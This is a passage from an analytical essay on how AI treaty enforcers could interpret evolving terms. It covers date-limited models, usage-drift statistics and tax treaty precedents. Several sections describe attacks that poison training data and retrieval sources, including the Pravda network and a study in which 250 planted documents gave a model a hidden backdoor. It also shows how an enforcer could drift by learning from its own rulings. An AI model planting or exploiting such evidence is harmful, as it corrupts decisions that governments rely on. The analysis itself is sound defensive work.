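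Retrieval fails if the archive is incomplete or slanted. Governments keep some instructions to their negotiators secret, and a state that publishes ten times as much as its neighbours will supply most of the passages. Dates can be wrong too, and an old document may come with a modern introduction or footnotes.

The other weakness is that a modern model still does the reading, and it may understand older prose less well. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite everyday reasoning questions in the prose of around 1800 while trying to keep the difficulty the same. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, answered 66.2% of the original questions correctly but only 54.0% of the rewritten ones. Larger models would probably lose less accuracy, and an AI treaty signed this decade won't be written in the style of 1800. But the effect could matter for an older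 treaty like the one on the San Juan.

### Models that have read nothing later

Researchers can avoid modern readers by training a model from scratch on text from before a set date. They train it on dated books, newspapers and records, and it answers questions or continues text as those sources might have. Luo and colleagues trained theirs, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie, a model nearly twice the size that they trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

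To check that TypewriterLM's training data contained nothing from after its cutoff, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how hard each event's description was for the model to predict, in bits per byte of text. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, as expected if its training data didn't cover the later events. A modern model's scores stayed roughly flat across the same period.

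They then asked several models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer earned credit only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The looser standard required only the detail.

| Model | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events leaked (strict) | Later events leaked (looser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, best version | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
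| Talkie, conversational version | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

TypewriterLM's apparent leakage is tiny, as one would expect from a model that recalled so little about even its own period. Talkie's result is more impressive because it recalled far more, but Levine and colleagues report that it has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks. TypewriterLM dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, apparently because of a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library catalogue listed the whole series under 1882, the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that the catalogue dated to 1789. They have not yet found where another version learned that the International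 Labour Organization dates from 1919. A retrieval archive that used the same catalogue dates would also admit these misdated volumes.

A cutoff also sets only the latest date of the training text. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose use had changed with industrialisation, it defined "wheel" as a disk turned by a locomotive, but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "matches" didn't mention the kind that light fires. These are only illustrations, since a different prompt might bring out a different sense. But an interpreter who needed the usage of 1858 would get a mixture of usage from two centuries. Narrowing the period would help, but it would leave much less text to learn from.

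Teaching such a model to answer questions can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers during training, and admit that this inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour. After this training, an early version produced lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting the example answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the".

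English models alone aren't enough for treaties either. Only the Spanish text of the San Juan treaty is authoritative, so an English model from 1858 would give no direct evidence of what "comercio" meant. Date-limited models now exist in other languages, including the Polish ones and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese. The Chinese project tests its cutoff on long annals that historians compiled after 1840, with entries arranged by the year they describe. The style should be similar on both sides of the cutoff, so if the model suddenly predicts later entries less well, the cause is more likely to be the events than the prose.

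The prospects are better for a treaty signed now. Researchers have trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year, including one family with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, mostly so that a model used to test financial forecasts can't have been trained on the outcome. Digital text is plentiful and usually easier to date than a scanned book. The parties to an AI treaty could train a model on text up to the day of signing and store it.

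That model would still have to judge later inventions. Someone would need to explain the new chip or vaccine research in terms it could process, and the wording of that explanation could determine the outcome. For example, "soldiers receive a medicine" and "a defence laboratory designs biological agents" might both describe the vaccine run.

### Measuring how a word's use has changed

A third method doesn't ask a model for a definition at all. It takes dated text from two periods and produces a number for how far a word's use has moved between them. A program represents the word's typical surroundings in each period as a list of numbers, called a vector, and compares the two vectors, often by their cosine similarity:

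similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the word's surroundings in the two periods have nothing in common. Suppose that 60 of every 100 uses of "peaceful" in policy documents in 2027 appear near words about aggression and 20 appear near words about armed forces, and that in 2037 the figures are 20 and 60. The similarity is then (60 × 20 + 20 × 60) / 4,000, or 0.6.

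So the number shows that something has changed, but not what. People may now use "peaceful" to mean non-military, or they may use it as before and write more about armies. Only the first is a change in meaning, and the argument about fixed and evolving meaning depends on telling the two apart. Phrases like "peaceful scientific purposes" are also rare, perhaps too rare for the statistics to work.

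The results can also depend on technical settings. Arbel and Hoffman used similar measurements on an insurance contract from the Hurricane Katrina lawsuits to see whether "flood" included man-made floods. Critics reran the analysis with two of the settings changed, first separately and then together. The resulting charts differed on whether man-made floods counted, and one failed the study's own quality check.

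In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro makes a more basic objection. He argues that legal interpretation by computer is a category error, because a model manipulates symbols without access to their meaning, and greater reliability would not fix that. He also faults theories that treat meaning as a historical fact to be recovered from usage, because they leave lawyers with no principled way to refuse a machine that measures usage.

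The objection that a language model relies on frequency of use is stronger than the objection that it doesn't understand the terms. If a system's definitions reliably matched what negotiators had recorded, the parties would have little reason to care whether it understood them. But frequency of use doesn't settle legal meaning, because under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must also consider context, purpose and any special meaning the parties intended. A definition that the negotiators agreed among themselves outweighs a different usage, however common that usage was in newspapers.

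### What did "peaceful scientific purposes" mean in 2027?

Suppose that forty states signed the specimen clause in 2027 and that its meaning is fixed. In 2037 the defence ministry's laboratory asks to train its vaccine model. A system could establish the 2027 meaning as follows:

1. Collect the treaty, its preparatory work, other treaties then in force and a sample of official and scientific writing from the five years before signing. Have people check the dates of anything important.
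2. Find every passage in which "peaceful" describes research or technology, in each authentic language.
3. Label each use as "non-aggressive", "non-military" or unclear, using several models and several wordings of the question. Send disagreements to human experts.
4. Weigh the passages by what they are. A statement that the other delegations heard and accepted counts for more than a newspaper column.
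5. Write the result as a short definition with its evidence attached, and apply that definition to the vaccine run as a separate task.

Suppose the search finds 400 passages. "Peaceful" means non-aggressive in 240 of them and non-military in 100, and 60 are unclear. By a simple count, the original meaning allows the run. But suppose also that 200 of the 240 come from one government with a large press office, and that a count by state finds twelve states using the word to mean non-aggressive, twenty using it to mean non-military and eight unclear. By that count, the original meaning doesn't allow the run. The software can do both counts in seconds, but it can't determine which one the treaty calls for.

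The definition should be open to disproof. For example, a record of the final session might show that one delegation said it would sign only if military laboratories were excluded, and that nobody objected. The word in the Chinese text might support only one of the senses. The parties could also withhold a fifth of the negotiating records until the system has written its definition, then test the definition against them. If those records show how delegations classified 30 possible projects, and the definition gets only 17 right, it has done little better than a coin toss. An article from 2036 about what "everyone understood" in 2027 would be much weaker evidence, because its author has seen what happened since.

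### Three different mistakes

The system could give a wrong answer about the vaccine run because it misunderstands the history. It might conclude that "peaceful" meant non-military in 2027 when the negotiators meant non-aggressive, perhaps because the archive lacked half the delegations' papers. Better documents can correct this kind of error.

The system might also identify the historical meaning correctly but misapply it. It could correctly define "peaceful" as non-aggressive and still refuse the run because soldiers will get the vaccine first, or because it doesn't recognise the new laboratory method and treats it as weapons work. More documents from 2027 won't fix this. The International Court of Justice avoided this mistake in the Kasikili/Sedudu case by combining an 1890 meaning with measurements from the 1990s, and an enforcer would similarly need a fixed definition and current scientific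 knowledge. Changing one fact at a time can expose the error. If the decision changes when the laboratory moves to a civilian ministry but the research stays the same, the system isn't applying its own definition.

Training on later events can also distort how a model interprets a term. Suppose that in 2034 a scandal reveals that a supposed vaccine project was developing weapons. A model trained on reports of it may then answer that vaccine research for soldiers never counted as "peaceful", and support this with real quotations from 2027. Each quotation would pass a check, so reviewers would have to look at what the model left out, or compare its answer with that of a model whose training ended before the scandal.

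Leakage also undermines the obvious test of these systems, which is whether they reach the same results as courts. Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT about "national origin" in the convention on racial discrimination, and it agreed with the International Court of Justice's majority without citing the case. It may have interpreted the term well or absorbed the Court's answer from its training text. The Right to Strike opinion of May 2026 would be a better test for any model whose training ended earlier, although the arguments on both sides had been public for decades. Even if a model matched the opinion perfectly, that would show only that it could predict the Court, which never decided what the drafters meant in 1948.

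## Can an AI enforcer follow state practice without being misled or misleading itself?

An AI enforcer that follows the parties' later practice has to keep reading new documents, while one that keeps a term's original meaning can ignore everything written after signing. Some of those documents will be written by people who know that machines read them, and others may be the enforcer's own past decisions. The evidence on these risks comes from chatbots and training experiments, so we can only infer how it applies to enforcers.

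### From records to a reading

An AI enforcer that follows state practice would collect records of what the parties have done under the treaty, attribute each act to a state, assess whether the acts show that the parties agree on a term's meaning (the legal test for subsequent practice), and then update its interpretation of that term.

Collecting evidence of state practice goes wrong when records are missing or the system makes them up. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that agents will have more trouble finding evidence of practice than reasoning about it. Deeks and Hollis ran into this problem when they asked ChatGPT which states had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. ChatGPT named Australia, among others. Its sources showed only that Australia supported a 12-mile limit for its own waters, and when Deeks and Hollis pressed it, ChatGPT said it had no evidence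 of an objection.

ChatGPT was no better at attributing practice to states. Deeks and Hollis asked it for evidence that ten states in Africa, Asia and Latin America accepted a rule on responsibility for private groups that a state controls. It offered one source for all ten, a South African university's report on the equal treatment of gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no relevant state practice. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but some attribution problems would be hard for anyone. For example, a company from one country might train a model in a second country for the defence ministry of a third. Maas and Olasunkanmi also worry that a government could keep its least defensible acts off its record by using deniable agents that private firms run in name only.

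A system can find a real act by the right state and still misjudge what it shows. To show that China's highest court enforces the ban on torture, ChatGPT cited two cases in which Chinese courts had overturned convictions based on confessions obtained by torture. But Deeks and Hollis found that the courts may have acted mainly because someone else had confessed to the crimes. A system that learns from how often acts occur could also miss a protest by one government among ten thousand routine approvals.

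The update can be hard to undo. Suppose the enforcer widens "peaceful" in March because of a forged circular and discovers the forgery in June. By then, laboratories will have completed training runs and other governments may have copied the wider reading in good faith, so there will be some real practice to support it.

### What if someone plants the evidence?

Planted evidence, unlike honest error, favours whoever planted it. Deeks and Hollis suspect that models' answers about international law depend on their training data and "turn more on the volume of that data than its origins". A model might then give more weight to the many statements by campaigners and scholars than to the fewer statements by governments, which matter more in law. Deeks and Hollis say they lack the data to prove this hypothesis. If it is right, officials have a reason to put their preferred readings into the text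 that models learn from.

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the point to treaties that AI agents follow. The parties could store the official text securely, but the evidence of practice is spread across many places, and nobody can easily guarantee that all of it is genuine. A party or an outsider could falsify some of it to skew how every party's agents interpret the treaty, or simply to discredit the treaty. Forgeries can fool human lawyers too, especially if they rely on a chatbot.

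The best-known attempt to influence chatbots in bulk is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories. The chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of their answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

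*Treaty-Following AI* cites the 33% figure as evidence that such campaigns work, but a later study found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) sent 13 prompts from Britain and Switzerland to four chatbots, repeating each one to get 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the sites to support the claim.

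The two results aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and didn't distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. Their own study was small, used only English and ran on a single day in April 2025. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study included questions about treaties. Still, the lower figure comes from the more transparent study, and 33% looks too high as an estimate of what an ordinary user would encounter.

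Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but an AI enforcer would ask them constantly. For example, it might ask how one government has applied "peaceful" to vaccine research for soldiers, and a forged circular might be the only document that answers the question.

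A model can pick up false material during training or when it searches for sources. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that a developer can block a model from retrieving bad sites, but removing what the model has already learned is much harder. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found that it held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

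A page in the archive may never influence a model. DFRLab tested an older Meta model on material from before its training ended. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages.

The share of bad material in the training text may also matter less than one would expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, while 100 were not. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), even though the largest had learned from over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250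 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

DFRLab cites the study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but the result is narrower than that. In the main experiment, the documents made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and it otherwise behaved normally. Documents meant to change how a model understands "peaceful" would have to compete with all the ordinary uses of the word, and the experiments didn't test that. DFRLab also calls a full retrain the only fix, but a similar fault slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues trained the model further on clean text.

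### States that leave more evidence

The record can be lopsided even if nobody forges anything. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from large collections of web text that developers use to train AI. State media here means outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In the English collection, the United States has 15.7 million pages, Russia has 8.3 million and Norway has about 2,100.

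They also separated government-controlled outlets from independent ones such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) The share jumped in 2016 because controlled outlets published more. It has jumped again since 2024, mainly because independent publishers have blocked the programs that collect web pages. This keeps their work from AI developers and leaves controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining record.

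State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so its overall influence may be slight, but its influence on a contested subject can be much larger. When Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes using a country's state media as sources, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was greatest with articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They conclude that governments have a growing incentive to use media control to shape what models produce.

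A newspaper commenting on a treaty isn't a government applying it, so a careful enforcer would set most of this material aside. But official documents are unequal too. Deeks and Hollis suggest that a model built on United Nations documents might be less open to contamination, but they point out that states could still influence it through the number and content of the documents they submit.

AI agents would widen the gap. If one party runs 1,000 agents, another runs ten, and each agent makes 100,000 treaty decisions a year, the larger party makes 100 million decisions and the smaller one makes a million. An enforcer that counted decisions would give the larger party's practice 99% of the weight, although in law each is one party whose agreement is necessary. Counting by party would correct the weighting, but the larger party would still have precedents for situations the smaller one had never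 met, and the smaller one might not have the staff to read them, let alone object.

### Does a machine's decision count as its state's practice?

A decision by an AI agent can be state practice only if it is an act of the state. The International Law Commission wrote, in its commentary on the rules for when a state is responsible for wrongful conduct, that an act of the state "must involve some action or omission by a ...". Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents' decisions could still qualify, because people deploy, configure and instruct the agents. They add that the parties could remove the doubt by agreeing in the treaty to accept responsibility for their agents.

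That would settle who is responsible, but it wouldn't show what anyone thinks the treaty means. Under the same rules, a state answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and its intentions generally don't matter. A state can therefore be responsible for an act it considers unlawful. If the defence ministry's agent approves the vaccine run by mistake, the ministry may owe the other parties an explanation, but it hasn't agreed that such runs are "peaceful".

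Subsequent practice requires the parties to know about and accept a common reading, but no official will have read most of an agent's 100,000 decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that treating these decisions as evidence of what states believe the law to be would be "far more contested" than treating them as conduct.

A treaty-following agent makes the problem worse because it refuses forbidden actions. A government shows how it understands a treaty partly through its choices, and the agent takes some of those choices away. If the agent turns down a run, the refusal shows how the agent read the clause or how cautious its settings were, and the government may have wanted the run to go ahead. The agents' logs could still be useful if a ministry reviewed them, published a summary of the readings it stands behind, and invited other governments to respond. The ministry's endorsement would then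 be the practice, and it would carry the same weight even if it covered only a hundred decisions.

### Learning from its own decisions

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents' decisions could protect a treaty against planted evidence. The agents would leave a huge, complete and verifiable record, and each could use the others' decisions as a reference point for its own. The parties could even specify in the treaty that "subsequent practice" refers mainly to what other treaty-following agents do. The agents would then tend to converge on one predictable reading, and flooding the web with articles would have little effect on it.

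Agents that read each other's rulings could converge on a mistake as easily as on a correct reading. If an enforcer wrongly approves a run in January, it will find that approval when it consults the record in February. By December it may find a dozen, and the error will have begun to look like settled practice. Other states' agents are a useful check only if they tend to make different mistakes, and agents built on similar models may not. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which models that debated a question often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. They also advise human lawyers to limit their use of AI in interpreting international law, if only to avoid "self-reinforcing interpretative loops". The same advice seems to apply to agents that rely on each other's rulings.

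A toy model shows how the loop works. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Put the possible readings of "peaceful" on a line, with the meaning at signing at 0 and higher numbers allowing more military involvement. Call the current reading x. Laboratories keep asking for a little more than that reading clearly allows, and some of their requests get through, so observed practice is always at x + b. In each period, the enforcer moves its reading a share a of the way towards practice:

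new x = x + a(x + b − x) = x + ab

The reading moves by ab each period, no matter how far it has already moved, so it never stops. If a is 0.2 and b is 5, it moves by 1 every period.

Now add a pull of strength c towards the original reading, perhaps from a regular comparison with a definition that the parties stored at signing:

new x = x + ab − cx

The reading settles where cx equals ab, which means at x = ab/c. If c is 0.05, it settles at 20.

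| Periods elapsed | Reading without the pull | Reading with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 19.9 |

The pull stops the drift, but only after the reading has moved a long way. To make it settle at 5, the parties would need a c of 0.2, as strong as the enforcer's response to practice. The two columns are also close together early on, so parties who checked after ten periods might not be able to tell whether the reading would settle.

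The drift is endless because the model is built so that practice moves whenever the reading does. If governments instead decide for themselves what to do, and practice stays at 5, the reading settles at 5 without the pull and at 4 with it. Stopping at 4 leaves the reading short of what governments actually do, which is a drawback if they have all agreed on the change. In this model, keeping the evidence independent of the enforcer's own rulings helps more than the pull does, which counts against using agents' decisions as the anchor.

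### Protecting the record

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that agents rely only on authenticated records of practice under the treaty. A foreign ministry could sign each document with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key could check that it came from the ministry and that nobody had altered it. This would stop most outside forgers, because agents would ignore unsigned articles, even millions of them. But a government can sign a misleading account of its own conduct, and a thief can sign with a stolen key. One government's signature also doesn't show that any other government accepted its reading of the treaty.

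The parties could go further and restrict the enforcer to a closed list of sources, such as a register where each party files its guidance, court rulings and objections. Some developers already use lists to exclude material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports filtering out sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Rival states would struggle to agree on a list of banned sites, because one party may regard another's official press as propaganda. A list of permitted sources should be easier to negotiate if each party can name its own.

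A closed list controls what the enforcer looks up, but not what the underlying model has already learned from the open web. Governments might not file conduct that embarrasses them, though it is often the most informative. A party with a large legal staff could fill the list unless the rules limited each party to one current statement per question.

The parties could also require a delay, perhaps a year, before a proposed update takes effect, so that they have time to expose a forgery or file an objection. If the enforcer notified every government of the new reading, a government's silence would be somewhat better evidence of acceptance, because that government could hardly claim it didn't know. But a delay is of little use unless someone with authority over the update examines it. In the toy model without the pull, an enforcer that updated only once every five periods would still drift indefinitely,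 though by an average of 0.2 per period instead of 1.

The three remedies work best together. A signature identifies the author, a closed list keeps out material that nobody vouched for, and a delay lets other governments respond. The parties should also exclude the enforcer's own rulings from the evidence unless a government has reviewed and endorsed them. In the earlier forty-party example, the enforcer would then find guidance from thirty-one governments and objections from two, and it would not change the meaning of "peaceful", however many vaccine runs other agents had approved.

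Under these rules, the enforcer would read signed statements more than it inferred agreement from behaviour. If all forty governments signed the same statement, they would have made a subsequent agreement. The enforcer would miss some real practice. For example, a register might have contained little of the conduct over tourist boats on the San Juan that persuaded Judge Skotnikov. But an enforcer that has to decide before a training run starts is probably better off missing some real practice than acting on practice that someone forged or that it created itself.

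## How could a treaty say which of its terms are fixed and which may change?

Treaties rarely state whether their terms can change, which is the main reason an AI enforcer has to look for the parties' intentions in old documents or later conduct. Negotiators who want "operations" to keep its 2027 meaning and "peaceful" to change as the parties later agree can say so in the treaty, which leaves the enforcer much less to infer.

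The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to say which of its terms are fixed and which may change. Under Article 31(4), an interpreter must give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, but a state that relies on a special meaning normally has to prove that the parties intended it. In 1933 Norway argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, that "Greenland" in several documents covered only the colonised part of the island. The judges gave the word its ordinary geographical meaning because Norway had not proved any other. A treaty can avoid this problem of proof by defining the term itself.

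*Treaty-Following AI* recommends giving special meanings to terms that have no settled definition, such as "self-replication" or "steganographic communication" (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text). The parties could also set their own rules of interpretation for different parts of the treaty, rank those rules in case they conflict, and add to them in later agreements. They could close likely loopholes in advance and include rules that take effect only if a particular technology arrives.

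Maas and Olasunkanmi base much of this on Article 31(4), which fits special meanings better than rules of interpretation. A clause requiring interpreters to follow the usage of 2027 is a rule for finding a word's ordinary meaning, not a special meaning. A better basis for such a clause, which they also mention, is that the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation are only defaults, so states can agree on others. The practical obstacles are larger than the legal ones. A longer text can introduce new ambiguities, and some governments lack the time or staff to negotiate one.

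### How tax treaties borrow words from national law

No treaty yet labels its terms as fixed or changeable for a machine. The closest working precedent comes from tax treaties, which stop two countries from taxing the same income twice. Most of the roughly 3,000 tax treaties draw on a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under Article 3(2) of the OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017), a term the treaty leaves undefined generally has the meaning given by the law of the country applying the treaty, as that law stands when the treaty is applied.

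Older versions of the clause didn't specify a date, so lawyers disagreed about whether it referred to the law at signing (a fixed reference) or the law when the tax fell due (a moving one). The question reached the courts in Canada.

Melford Developments, a Canadian property company, borrowed C$6 million in 1973. A German bank guaranteed the loan for a fee of 1% a year. Canada's 1956 treaty with West Germany exempted the bank's business profits from Canadian tax but let Canada tax interest. The treaty didn't define "interest", and undefined terms took their meaning from each country's "laws in force". In 1974 Canada's parliament passed a law that treated guarantee fees as interest, and the government then demanded 15% of each fee.

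In *The Queen v. Melford Developments Inc* (1981), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against the government. Justice Urie held that treating a fee as interest does not make it interest. He also read "laws in force" as the laws in force when the treaty was negotiated, because he found it hard to believe that the two countries had meant to let one of them, acting alone, "enlarge, restrict or otherwise vary" the treaty's words. He rejected the same redefinition in a similar case under Canada's treaty with the United States. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the government's appeal in *Melford* in 1982.

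The fixed reading protected the bank but was broader than the case required. If every undefined term kept its 1956 meaning, tax officials would have to apply those meanings to modern finance.

Parliament responded in 1984 with what is now the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Conventions Interpretation Act* (1985). It gives undefined treaty terms their meaning in Canadian tax law "as amended from time to time", whatever the treaty provides, unless the context requires otherwise. It made an exception for guarantee fees under older treaties if the guarantee dated from before 23 June 1983. The act binds Canadian courts, but under the Vienna Convention a state can't use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. An AI enforcer built to follow Canadian law would have had to adopt the new meaning, while one built to follow the treaty might have kept the old one.

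The OECD also chose a moving reference. Its *Commentary on Article 3 Concerning General Definitions* reports that the OECD's tax committee concluded that the law at the time of application should prevail, and amended the model in 1995 to make this explicit. But the commentary adds that a state should not be able to make a treaty "partially inoperative" by later changing the meaning of terms the treaty leaves undefined. The current meaning does not apply if the context requires another, and context includes what the states intended at signing and what the term means in the other country's law. Under this rule, a country could probably update "interest" to cover a new kind of bond, but not to cover wages.

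Since 2017 the model has also let the two countries' tax authorities agree on a meaning that takes precedence over the one in national law, as the OECD (2017) explained when it proposed the change. According to an article on Mondaq, the BEPS Monitoring Group, a network of tax specialists linked to campaign groups, objected that the change went far beyond clarification because it let officials override domestic law.

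A state that regrets a term may also try to escape it through a general rule against abuse. In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L* (2021), a Luxembourg company claimed a treaty exemption from tax on a large gain from shares whose value came mainly from property in Canada. The government invoked its general rule against tax avoidance. Raymer (2021), in *SCC relies on treaty in finding foreign company exempt from paying tax*, reports that the company won in the Supreme Court of Canada by six votes to three. The majority held that the government could not use the rule to renegotiate the treaty.

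Tax treaties can tolerate two countries giving the same word different meanings because officials can settle any double taxation later and refund the money, but nobody can undo a training run. If each party's own law defined "peaceful" in an AI treaty, each could permit whatever its laboratories wanted. An AI treaty that borrowed a definition would therefore need to take it from a source that no single party controls.

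### Four drafting choices

For each term, the parties could fix its meaning as of a given date, let it follow a named source, let it change only by agreed decision, or let it change within stated limits.

Units and counting rules are well suited to having their meanings fixed as of a set date. The parties gain little from letting the meaning of "operation" change, and a laboratory planning a year-long training run needs to know how the enforcer will count. The treaty should record the meaning as well as the date, or somebody will have to reconstruct that meaning later. A fixed term stops serving its purpose when circumstances change, as when developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

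A treaty can define a term by a named source, such as the current edition of a technical standard. This suits vocabulary that specialists revise for reasons unrelated to the treaty. But one party may control the source, as Canada did in Melford's case, or the source may disappear. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set the limit on airlines' liability for lost cargo in francs defined by a weight of gold, and American regulators converted these into dollars at the official gold price. After the United States abolished that price in 1978, courts had to work out the limit, until the US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the last official conversion could stand.

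A rule that terms change only by agreed decision works well for numbers and lists, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses one for its annexes. Enforcers use the old version until the parties adopt a new one, so neither a software update nor a large volume of documents can alter it. The rule can lead to deadlock, because a party that benefits from an outdated number can refuse to change it.

If the parties expect a term to change but want to limit how far, they can state bounds in the treaty. In the commentary on its model tax treaty, the United Nations (2017) offers an optional clause that lets a country cut its company tax rate freely until the rate falls below a floor. The floor is either an agreed figure or 60% of the other country's rate, whichever is lower. Suppose the agreed figure is 12% and the other country's rate is 25%. The floor is then 12%, because 60% of 25% is 15%. If the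 first country cuts its rate from 20% to 10%, the two must consult. If the talks stall, the other country can stop applying several of the treaty's tax limits for payments to companies, six months after a public notice. To prevent evasion, the clause treats a 20% rate as 10% if the country lets companies deduct half their income.

Bounds can fail because the parties choose them at signing, when they know least. Suppose an AI treaty lets an agency lower the limit of 10^26 operations by up to half each year, but never below 10^25. If the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, the limit should be about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. By then the agency would have reached the floor, and the limit would be about eight times too high.

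### Cases decided at signing

Definitions also need interpreting, so negotiators could add an annex of worked cases, each giving some facts, the agreed answer and a sentence of reasons. One might describe an army hospital that trains a model to design influenza vaccines, which soldiers will receive first, with the agreed answer that the treaty permits it. The annex would be part of the treaty, and any proposed reading or new model would have to reproduce its answers before the enforcers adopted it. Testers should reword each case several times, since models' answers can depend on wording, and change irrelevant details in case a model has memorised the published versions.

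The OECD's experience suggests that examples also need careful drafting. Its commentary uses a cruise to explain "international traffic", a term that helps determine which country may tax a shipping company. In 2000 the commentary stated that a cruise beginning and ending in the same country, without a foreign stop, was not international traffic. But the definition excluded only trips within the other country, not the shipping company's own, so the OECD corrected the example in 2005. The United Nations commentary also defines a "stop", which requires that passengers may go ashore, even briefly, at a scheduled destination.

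An annex needs a rule for conflicts between a case and a definition. The case should probably prevail because the parties considered those exact facts, but that rule would make a careless example harder to correct.

Agreed cases settle the situations they describe and others that differ only trivially. They also expose drift when a model that gave the agreed answer last year gives a different one this year. They are less useful for settling the reasons for an answer. An enforcer could match every answer in the annex by following a rule nobody intended, just as the San Juan judges reached one result by three different lines of reasoning. Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact help rule out such unintended rules. If replacing the army hospital's vaccine with a more contagious virus reverses the answer, fewer rules fit both cases.

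A model with a perfect score could also still make many mistakes. A model that gets 1.5% of cases wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all 200 independent cases correctly, so full marks on 200 cases can't confidently rule out an error rate a little below 1.5%. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 treaty decisions a year would make well over a thousand mistakes. This estimate assumes that the annex resembles the real work, which it probably won't, because negotiators will agree most readily on easy cases and can't include inventions that nobody has thought of. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arise, which would fill some of the gaps.

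### The specimen clause with labels

With labels in brackets, the specimen clause might read:

> "Each Party shall refrain from training (decision) an advanced AI system, meaning one whose training uses more than 10^26 (decision) operations (fixed), except for peaceful (bounded) scientific (source) purposes."

The treaty would then explain each label:

| Term | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "training" | Decision | Covers the methods on an agreed list. A run using an unlisted method waits 90 days for a decision, then may go ahead |
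| 10^26 | Decision | Stays the same until the parties change it |
| "operations" | Fixed | Each addition or multiplication counts as one, at any precision |
| "scientific" | Source | Follows the definition of research and development in the current *Frascati Manual* |
| "peaceful" | Bounded | Always covers preventing disease in civilians and never covers designing weapons. In between, keeps its meaning at signing unless all parties agree on another |
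| Any other word | Fixed | Keeps its meaning at signing |

The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, is well maintained, but China isn't a member of the OECD and might insist on a different source.

Suppose a company reports a planned commercial run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit, but got that figure by counting two low-precision calculations as one. Under the fixed rule the true count is 1.98 × 10^26, so the enforcer refuses. If the run really uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations, the enforcer allows it, even if the company chose the size to stay under the limit. The company might train the same model for another 9.9 × 10^25 operations a month later. It is unclear from the labels whether that is one training run or two, so the annex should include a case in which successive runs on the same model count together.

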